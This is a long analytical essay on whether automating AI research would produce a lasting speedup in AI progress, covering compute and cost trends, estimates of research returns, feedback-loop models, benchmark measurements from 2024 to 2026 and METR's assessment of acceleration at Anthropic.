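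To test one part of the model, the researchers compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 language models. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups compared. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

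They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, four years later than on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

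These forecasts cannot show whether automation would speed up research, because the model assumes that extra labour, human or AI, makes no difference. But Whitfill and colleagues find the same link to compute when they add labour to the equation, as long as growth in labour and compute slows together. The two would slow together after full automation, because a company that buys fewer new chips also adds fewer automated researchers.

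### Chips, power and money

Growth in AI compute shows little sign of slowing yet. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had also doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September, it found that the record for power capacity had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

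A seven-month doubling time means growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a ten-month doubling time about 2.3-fold. Chips that do more work per watt presumably account for most of the difference. Even with these efficiency gains, five more years at the present rate would require 64 times as much power at the largest site.

Money could run short first. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and projected that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an early draft by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), estimates that all the costs of building a leading model, taken together, have grown roughly tenfold every two years over the past six years. If that continued, a single model would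 cost more than 1% of US GDP in 2028.

One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion. *Import AI 459* (Clark, 2026) reports a preliminary estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025. Another four years of the same trend would take the cost of one model from 1% of GDP to all of it. Fortune (2024) reports a similar warning from Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, that the hardware cost of one model could in theory pass US GDP around the mid-2030s. Heim said that to spend 1% of GDP on a training run, "the capabilities need to be quite good".

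Better AI may earn its developers more money to spend on chips. Davidson and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. They note that human research has no modern equivalent, because a richer economy can build more machines but does not have more children who grow up to be scientists. They think the trend in costs is unlikely to continue unless AI raises output.

Investors seem to be counting on something like this. In a study of what AI investment implies about expected growth, Wachter cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. According to the study, productivity has to rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 in the near term for investors just to break even on their latest spending. This is evidence of what investors believe, and they have been wrong about new technologies before.

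Revenue can only postpone the problem, though, when costs rise this fast. If AI doubled US output, the same share of GDP would pay for about seven more months of the trend. Raising the share from 1% to 10% would pay for two more years. Money also does little to shorten the years it takes to build a chip factory. As Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) notes, AI developers might get more chips for a while by taking a larger share of world production, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

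Compute could well keep growing at its present rate for a few more years, especially if AI becomes much more profitable. But that rate seems unlikely to last through the 2030s unless an economic transformation is already under way.

### Automation in stages

Full automation could also bring a smaller speedup because AI takes over research gradually. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that automation is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event and is, in an important sense, already under way. Partial automation uses up some of the easy gains, so the final step to full automation adds less than a comparison with unaided humans would suggest.

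Forethought defines the length of this transition by comparing the effect of adding 1% more AI labour with that of adding 1% more human labour. The transition starts when the AI effect is a tenth as large as the human one and ends when it is nine tenths as large. Forethought says these cut-offs are arbitrary, and for any reasonable choice the transition could take anywhere from months to decades. It should be quickest where the tasks are similar to one another, are done entirely on computers and have plenty of data, which describes software research better than chip manufacturing.

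Each kind of research also has a built-in delay before an improvement can help to produce the next one.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Initial speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model, much less for fine-tuning | 2–20 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | Highly uncertain; perhaps 2–4 times from AI that designs chips 100 times as fast as people |
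| Chip production | Years to build new factories | Probably the smallest |

The middle estimate comes from interviews about chip design and is for how fast computing power per dollar improves. The interviewees also considered a perfect chip design, which might give 10 to 100 times as much computing power per dollar. If that gain came within two years, hardware would improve 4 to 14 times as fast as usual.

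These delays limit how much a company can gain in a short time. In 18 months, it could train about six leading models one after another, each helping to build the next. By then, AI-designed chips might only be starting to arrive, and new factories would have contributed nothing.

Over a longer period, the delays could help a speedup last. Better chips may be coming into use when the first gains from automated software research begin to fade, and a larger supply of them could follow some years later. Forethought adds that rapid software progress could shorten the later delays. A company's pace might then dip and recover several times. This would be hard to recognise as a single step, but the average pace could still be high.

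Gradual automation also weakens the argument less than the smaller final step suggests. Two hypothetical companies with the same chips illustrate this. The first gets no help from AI for three years, makes three years of software progress, and then automates everything at once. The second automates in stages over the same period and makes 1.5, 2 and 2.5 years of progress in successive years, or six in total. When full automation arrives, the first company's pace might jump fourfold while the second's barely changes, but the second is ahead by three years of progress.

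In Jones's model, the company that is behind can never overtake the one ahead. If it caught up, both companies would have the same software, automated staff and remaining ideas, so they would move at the same pace from then on. The company ahead has used up more of the easy gains, but it keeps the progress they produced. Its smaller final step matters mainly to forecasters, who may expect a dramatic jump when existing progress already includes most of the benefit.

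### Speedup that is already in the trend

It is easy to make that mistake in a calculation. Suppose a target is six years away at the pace researchers would manage without AI. AI assistance has already raised the pace to 1.5 times that level, and full automation would raise it to 3 times the no-AI level. A forecaster extends the recent trend, finds that the target is four years away, and then divides the four years by three to account for full automation.

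| Forecast | Calculation | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 6 ÷ 1 | 6 |
| Present assistance continues | 6 ÷ 1.5 | 4 |
| Full automation, counted correctly | 6 ÷ 3 | 2 |
| Full automation, with present assistance counted twice | 4 ÷ 3 | 1.3 |

The threefold estimate measures the gain over researchers with no AI, while the four-year forecast already includes researchers with AI. Full automation would only double the recent pace, so the correct answer is 4 ÷ 2, or two years. The error from using the threefold figure grows as AI assistance improves. If AI had already doubled the pace, the same mistake would turn a correct answer of two years into one year.

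A speedup multiplier is meaningful only with a stated baseline, such as research with no AI, with the AI of 2024, or with the systems in use six months before full automation. The same event could be a tenfold speedup over the first baseline and a twofold speedup over the last.

A steady trend can also depend on a rising contribution from AI. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, so research without AI would slow by 10% a year, but AI's help grows just enough to keep progress constant. After five years, unaided research would run at only 59% of its original pace, so AI would have to make research 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be to maintain the trend. Extending the trend for five years therefore assumes that speedup. If automation then went no further, progress would slow.

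This weakens any claim that a coming speedup can simply be added to the progress forecasters already expect. It does not make the speedup less real, and anyone who measures distance and pace from the same starting point avoids the problem. That will be difficult for outsiders, because most of the automation takes place inside companies that publish little about it.

### Researchers that learn only between versions

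The earlier objection that models gain deep skills only when developers train a new version is more serious for a lasting speedup than for a brief one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says companies build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He thinks this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not close.

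Suppose AI systems can develop their own successors without human help, but can absorb an unfamiliar idea only by training a new version. A discovery requires researchers to master five such ideas, each building on the one before. A human team that takes two months over each idea finishes in ten months. An AI system might think 200 times as fast, but if each version takes three months to train, it finishes in 15. Running a million copies does not help, because they all have to wait for the same version. If training took one month, the AI system would finish in five months, twice as fast as the humans.

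Much research, however, applies known skills to new cases, and automated researchers would do this very quickly. Growing compute would keep supplying them with such work, because larger experiments make new improvements possible. If compute growth slowed, this supply would dwindle. The remaining research would mostly depend on learning new things, and the pace would gradually fall back towards what humans could achieve. On this view, a slowdown in compute growth would remove nearly all of the speedup, rather than just half of it.

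A system could do every AI research task without human help and still find fundamentally new methods too slowly to be useful. It would meet a definition of full automation that covers only who does the work, not how long it takes. One reply is that such a system has automated perhaps 98% of AI research rather than all of it. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it depends on speed, which the definition leaves out.

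The stronger reply is the earlier one, which is that AI that took present methods to their limits could probably find new ones, including a faster way to learn. To automate everything within the current approach, AI would need some ability to make significant advances, much as an AI system that could replace research engineers would have to be fairly good at most other software engineering.

The objection may also rely too heavily on the distinction between learning and development. If AI can design a training course for a missing skill, create the practice problems and produce an updated model within days, it would in effect be learning quickly, even if people called the result a new version. Forethought's three-month figure is for training a leading model, and fine-tuning takes much less time. Most of the disagreement is about whether fine-tuning can teach the deep skill that original research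 needs, which is still unknown.

The objection does show that full automation need not bring a predictable, lasting speedup. A method for fast learning could arrive in the first month or after ten years, and a slow-learning AI system could not reliably reach it through incremental work. But the early burst of routine improvements might be enough to reach a near target that mostly needs existing skills and more compute.

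### Outlasting the remaining distance

All of these threats depend on how much progress the speedup has to deliver. If AI progress runs at *m*(*t*) times the baseline rate at time *t*, then AI that is *D* years of baseline progress from the target reaches it when the area under *m*(*t*) equals *D*. The rate may rise, fall or recover before then, and later changes don't affect the arrival date.

Suppose automation doubles the overall rate of progress today, and compute growth halves two years later. For simplicity, assume that software progress responds to the slowdown immediately, so the overall rate drops straight back to its old level.

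| Years of progress left | Doubled rate throughout | Doubled rate, then compute slows | No speedup, and compute slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 4 years |
| 6 | 3 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 18 years | 38 years |

The slowdown makes no difference to the nearest target, because AI reaches that target six months before the slowdown begins. It delays the middle target by one year and the most distant one by eight. Forethought thinks that once AI automates software research, software progress will probably advance by at least three years' worth before it slows back down. If that is right, someone who believes transformative AI is about three years of progress away has little reason to worry about the chip supply of the 2030s. But someone who thinks it is 20 years of progress away needs either a speedup that lasts through a decade of slower compute growth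 or a feedback loop strong enough not to depend on fast compute growth.

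## Whether research returns are high enough for sustained acceleration

Software progress can keep accelerating without new chips only if the returns parameter, *r*, is above 1. Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over their work, because people already do the same kind of research. If software efficiency has doubled more than once for each doubling of human research effort, automated researchers might multiply faster than new ideas get harder to find.

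### Returns on past research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gathers estimates of *r*, most of them by Epoch AI, from several fields. Each estimate compares how fast software efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. For algorithms in general, efficiency on problems with large datasets improved by a median of 28% a year. Research effort, measured by the number of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, grew by roughly 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Efficiency therefore grew about four times as fast, which makes *r* about 4.

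Tadepalli also reports two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), including one for language models.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | |
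| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | |

Most of these figures are above 1, and the one for language models is probably the most relevant. But the number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew. Epoch AI's computer vision figure also measures the cost of training a system, whereas a company gets more automated researchers when AI becomes cheaper to run.

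Forethought thinks the true value for AI software is higher than these figures because they leave out some kinds of progress. Counting gains from better fine-tuning and supporting programs, in addition to those from better training, might double *r*, and counting new capabilities might double it again. After these adjustments, Forethought's best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4. That would not be unusual compared with hardware, since Davidson earlier estimated *r* at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. The adjustments are guesses, though, and without them several of the estimates are too close to 1 to settle the question.

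An *r* above 1 may not be enough either, because of the limits on parallel research that Trammell describes. A company could not avoid these limits by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store.

### Returns on fixed hardware

All these estimates come from periods when computing power was growing quickly. Each increase let researchers try ideas at a scale nobody had reached before, where improvements may have been easy to find. If companies stopped adding chips, this source of improvements would run out. For this reason, Forethought lowers its best guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2, which puts the threshold for acceleration well inside the range.

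Some of the evidence Tadepalli uses points in the same direction. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the amounts of compute used in leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year. That rate is too low as a forecast for a company that already has an enormous number of chips, since scale-dependent ideas would still help it. But the results show how much past software progress relied on growing compute.

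Labour might be able to replace some of the missing compute, but how much depends on which experiments matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tests this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when it counts all research compute. This means that labour can replace compute very easily. The estimate is −0.10, effectively zero, when it assumes that research depends on experiments near the size of the leading models. In that case, extra labour is almost useless without more compute.

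This disagreement matters more for a one-time speedup than the exact value of *r* does. If *r* is somewhat below 1, automation can still produce a large speedup, which then fades if compute stays constant. If the elasticity is close to zero, automation may produce hardly any speedup.

In Forethought's example of a speedup that fades, software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation, *r* is 0.7 and the supply of chips is fixed. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After about ten months, software is about 30 times as efficient as at the start. Forethought says this is very roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined, so a company could stop adding chips and still roughly maintain today's pace for a year.

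The returns will also change over time. Software cannot improve forever on the same chips, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. If full automation arrives sooner, more room for improvement will be left, and *r* is more likely to be high enough for acceleration. Forethought points out that people could hold progress near a constant rate by restricting research when it seemed too fast and relaxing the rules when it seemed too slow, as governments did with COVID lockdowns. A steady pace would require this kind of active management, since *r* is very unlikely to equal exactly 1 on its own.

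### Simulating the first year

Forethought has also simulated how much progress would follow full automation if compute stayed constant. It ran the model many times, drawing each of the main inputs at random from a range:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8.
- *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, which amounts to 6 to 16 years of total AI progress at the recent rate.

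In about 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years of total progress within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten. In about 40% of the runs, it made at least three years of progress within four months, and in about 10% it made at least ten. Forethought thinks that 30 years of progress in one year would require either an entirely new approach to AI or a far larger possible gain in efficiency than it considers plausible.

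The initial speedup accounts for much of this progress. The table applies the model's equation to several values of *r*, with λ and the labour share both set to 0.5. It omits the limits on software, which would somewhat lower the figures in the last row.

| *r* | Years of total progress in the first year, software starts 4 times as fast | Years of total progress in the first year, software starts 8 times as fast |
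|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

Whether AI makes three years of progress depends more on the size of the initial speedup than on whether acceleration follows. With Forethought's median starting speedup of eightfold, AI makes more than three years of progress even if *r* is 0.8 and the pace falls throughout the year. With a fourfold start, AI makes less than three years of progress even if *r* is 1.2 and the pace keeps rising.

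Forethought calls the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in its exact numbers. The ranges rely heavily on judgement, particularly for the limits on software. The simulation also assumes an elasticity between labour and compute of 1, although one of the two possibilities for leading companies is a value near zero. The assumption that compute stops growing, however, is conservative. The simulation should persuade sceptics only if they already accept that a large initial speedup is likely.

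The six-year path to a singularity in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, relies on a wider set of feedback loops. Tadepalli points out that Davidson and colleagues inferred the growth rate of software researchers, 110% a year, from the rest of their calibration instead of measuring it. They also note that growth could trail off if AI took over new tasks too slowly. The result is therefore a good demonstration that several moderate feedback loops can combine into an explosive one, but weak evidence about when this might happen.

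### More researchers and a wider range of tasks

Most estimates of *r* measure how quickly AI becomes more efficient, which determines how many automated researchers a company can run. They may miss how quickly AI becomes able to do new research tasks. Tadepalli models the two separately, calling them efficiency and capability.

Standard growth models add all research labour together, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same problem arises when a model treats a million copies of a weak AI system as a substitute for a better one.

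In his model, acceleration without new chips or more human researchers requires fast progress in both efficiency and capability. If AI becomes cheaper to run but cannot take on new tasks, the work that still needs people holds research back. If AI takes on new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, companies have to spread the same computing power over more and more work, which adds no research labour. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find.

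The efficiency condition is close to the usual one, but uses the cost of running AI where possible. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of data. Tadepalli averages four measures of efficiency, giving half the weight to the first in the table. He then divides the average by staff growth at leading companies. The last two columns use other measures of research effort that he mentions.

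| Measure of efficiency | Annual gain | *r* using staff at leading companies | *r* using staff and experiment compute | *r* using research staff across the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Compute needed to train image recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
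| Language model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The last column is so high because research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23% a year. Leading companies are hiring much faster, and their work probably matters most for the best models, but they also use ideas developed elsewhere, so a small company that doubles its staff does not double the research it can learn from. Some of the growth rates also cover different periods. Tadepalli measures hiring mainly since late 2022, while three of his four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade before. With evidence this mixed, 1.07 should not count as evidence that *r* is above 1.

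Tadepalli estimates the capability return from how quickly the share of research that only people can do is shrinking. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research it could not do before. After adjusting for staff growth and for how much unfinished tasks slow the rest, he gets a capability return of 3.45. This return also has to exceed 1 for acceleration, so capability looks much less likely than efficiency to be the obstacle.

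However, that estimate relies on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 test tasks with measured completion times took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. If Tadepalli fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the capability return would fall to about 1.4, much closer to the threshold.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

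- Both conditions held in 49% of them, and progress accelerated without new chips or more human researchers.
- Only the capability condition held in 37%.
- Only the efficiency condition held in 7%.
- Neither held in 7%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. His more reliable finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

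These results cast some doubt on Forethought's decision to raise *r* for new capabilities. In Tadepalli's model, learning new tasks cannot make up for slow growth in the number of automated researchers. But his estimate of efficiency may be too low, because it mostly measures the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. If AI became much better than people at choosing research directions, he would count that as an efficiency gain, but it could easily fail to show up in the cost of reaching a fixed test score.

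His model also leaves out experiment compute and never reaches full automation, so it is most useful for the period when AI takes over research task by task. It can't show what would happen once AI did all of the research.

If either condition fails, there could still be a one-time speedup. When only the capability condition holds, a company can make up for slow efficiency gains by buying more chips to run more automated researchers. When only the efficiency condition holds, the remaining human tasks limit how much research the company can do. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour could raise research capacity at most 5.9-fold if it covered half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it covered 90%. These limits are very generous because they ignore experiments, and progress would speed up by less than capacity does.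 In the strictest version of Benjamin Jones's model, the corresponding limits are twofold and tenfold. The speedup from a loop that stalls because people still have to do some of the work might therefore be modest or very large.

### The strength of today's loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop already is. They multiply the strengths of its three links: from better AI to more research effort, from research effort to better algorithms, and from better algorithms back to better AI. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

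Researchers have used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, to study the feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up AI research. With the available data, they calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the productivity gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the effect would have to become about 1.7 times as strong. They also find ample evidence that the effect has been growing, so the loop could pass the threshold in the near future.

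In a July 2026 research note for METR, two of the economists called their paper's calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are unreliable evidence, and AI could speed up an engineer's work without speeding up the company's research by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. They also list two estimates of how fast algorithms improve across all stages of model development, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with these uncertainties.

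Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it, because AI will probably improve some algorithms much more than others. If training a model involves two processes and AI improves only one, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost. Progress may accelerate while AI improves the easier process and then slow sharply, resulting in a one-time gain but no lasting change in the rate of progress.

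Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check its work, such as in making finished models run faster. It may help less with new model designs, which are harder to test. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Rapid improvement in a few such areas would therefore be weak evidence for sustained acceleration.

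Naam is considerably more sceptical, putting the shortfall at 5 to 10 times on the best current data. Some of his evidence comes from AI's work inside the companies that build it. At OpenAI, models working without human help completed only 86% of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam would have expected the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to achieve that success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. At Anthropic, AI helped with or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

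These figures are strong evidence that AI research was still far from fully automated in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because AI does not have to work alone to speed up research. An engineer who corrects an AI system every 15 minutes could still get much more done than without it. Naam also acknowledges that OpenAI's research tasks differ from METR's benchmark tasks, so the 16-fold gap does not measure how much benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities.

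### What a weak loop adds

Naam agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but their estimates imply very different one-time speedups. If the loop has strength *x* and compute keeps growing, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1 − *x*). For Naam, the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong to reach 1, so *x* is between 0.1 and 0.2 and the pace rises by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.25. For Cunningham and colleagues, *x* is about 9/15, or 0.6, and the factor is about 2.5.

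In the last two rows of the table, experiments have half the weight in research, so only half of *r* counts towards the loop. The language model estimate of *r* is well above 1, but with this weighting it would still produce only a one-time speedup.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Software progress compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, 10 times too weak | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| Naam, 5 times too weak | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
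| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| Tadepalli's efficiency estimate, *r* = 1.07 | 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Language models, *r* = 1.89 | 0.95 | 18 times |

The figures for Naam and for Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI that still needs human researchers, and recent progress already includes some of the benefit of such AI. Full automation could strengthen the feedback loop and would also add a great deal of labour at once. If Naam is right about the loop, feedback would add at most a quarter to the pace of software progress, so almost all of any large speedup would have to come from the extra labour.

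Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that the loop could have a large effect well before it sustains itself. If its strength rose from 0.6 to 0.8, software progress would eventually go from 2.5 times to five times as fast as it would be without feedback. Progress could therefore accelerate for years while the loop grew stronger, then settle at a much higher pace if the loop stopped strengthening just short of sustaining itself.

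## What the measurements of 2024 to 2026 show

AI progress has sped up at least once since 2024. Public benchmark scores began to rise faster around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering it. Anthropic's internal data suggest that its progress sped up again after October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is much harder to tell whether the pace is still rising, because most of the evidence comes from a few recent models.

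### The speedup of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows comparison of models released years apart. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the highest score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In September 2026, it estimated a pace of 14 points a year over the previous two years. If progress had kept accelerating, the newer figure should have been higher. The public index therefore looks like a one-time speedup that nearly doubled the overall pace and has lasted for more than two years. However, the newer figure is an average, so it could hide a gradual rise, such as from 12 to 16 points a year.

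Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more formal test. It uses four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, on a logarithmic scale
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves.

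| Curve | Trajectory it represents |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Unchanged rate |
| Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models | Level jump, change of rate, or both |
| One straight line, with a single break if the data support it | Unchanged rate or one change of rate |
| Log-augmented, quadratic, power-law and exponential curves (four in all) | Continuing acceleration |
| Hyperbolic curve | Acceleration that reaches infinity at a finite date |

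Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, used it to predict later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves on their predictions up to six months ahead. This is a harder test than fitting the whole series, because a flexible curve can match past scores closely and still forecast badly.

On every measure except WeirdML, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast, so capabilities seem to have undergone both a jump in level and a one-time speedup in 2024. But several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not estimate a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, since companies began using more inference compute and more reinforcement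 learning within the same few months.

WeirdML scores fitted a single straight line, showing no speedup. This could be because companies have not concentrated on training models for the test's restricted conditions, but the series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show a speedup mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

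Growth in time horizons sped up by a similar amount. *METR Time Horizons* reports recent growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which is about 2.1 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Figures quoted by Understanding AI show that a single speedup can easily look like continuing acceleration.

| Models | Time between releases | Increase in time horizon | Implied doubling time |
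|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 21 months | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 months | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 3 to 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The doubling time falls in every row. However, if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 9 hours instead of 12, the last doubling time would be 3.8 months, and the pace would have changed only once. METR cannot distinguish 9 hours from 12 with much confidence because its test has too few long tasks.

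### A jump at Claude Mythos

The AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. The scores of Anthropic's models rose in a nearly straight line until April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's graph, this model scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

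Anthropic calculated how much the trend had steepened, using two different starting points for the change.

| Model at which the trend changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Both rows use the same scores, but moving the break by one model makes the apparent speedup more than twice as large, because Mythos Preview then influences the later trend even more.

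Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored in line with the earlier trend. Mythos Preview may have been a larger model than those in the Opus series, which would have raised its score once without speeding up later progress. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers who had little help from AI. In April, then, a one-time jump was at least as plausible as a lasting speedup, and there was little reason to attribute either to AI.

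Thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because progress has continued at the faster pace since Mythos. METR included those models in its investigation of the company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, data on headcount and spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

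The main measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI scores since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as they did between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and the assessment team disagreed among themselves.

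The measurement includes three unreleased models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a greater acceleration than the 1.7-fold figure Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models.

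METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is consistent with the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasoning as a process of elimination: a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup, but none of these explains why it has lasted so long.

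That last step is open to doubt. Epoch AI's results suggest that one change in training methods, the move to reasoning models, kept public progress running faster for about two years. A newer breakthrough could do the same at Anthropic. METR may have seen good evidence against this, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

METR's staff initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. They changed their minds after seeing confidential data, which is some evidence that the data were persuasive. It is weaker evidence than the data themselves would be, especially as METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

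METR lists several ways in which it could have the size of the speedup wrong.

| Reasons the estimate may be too high | Reasons the estimate may be too low |
|---|---|
| Factors other than AI may have contributed more to progress | Some growth rates have risen further very recently |
| The AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check | AI may soon automate more research tasks |
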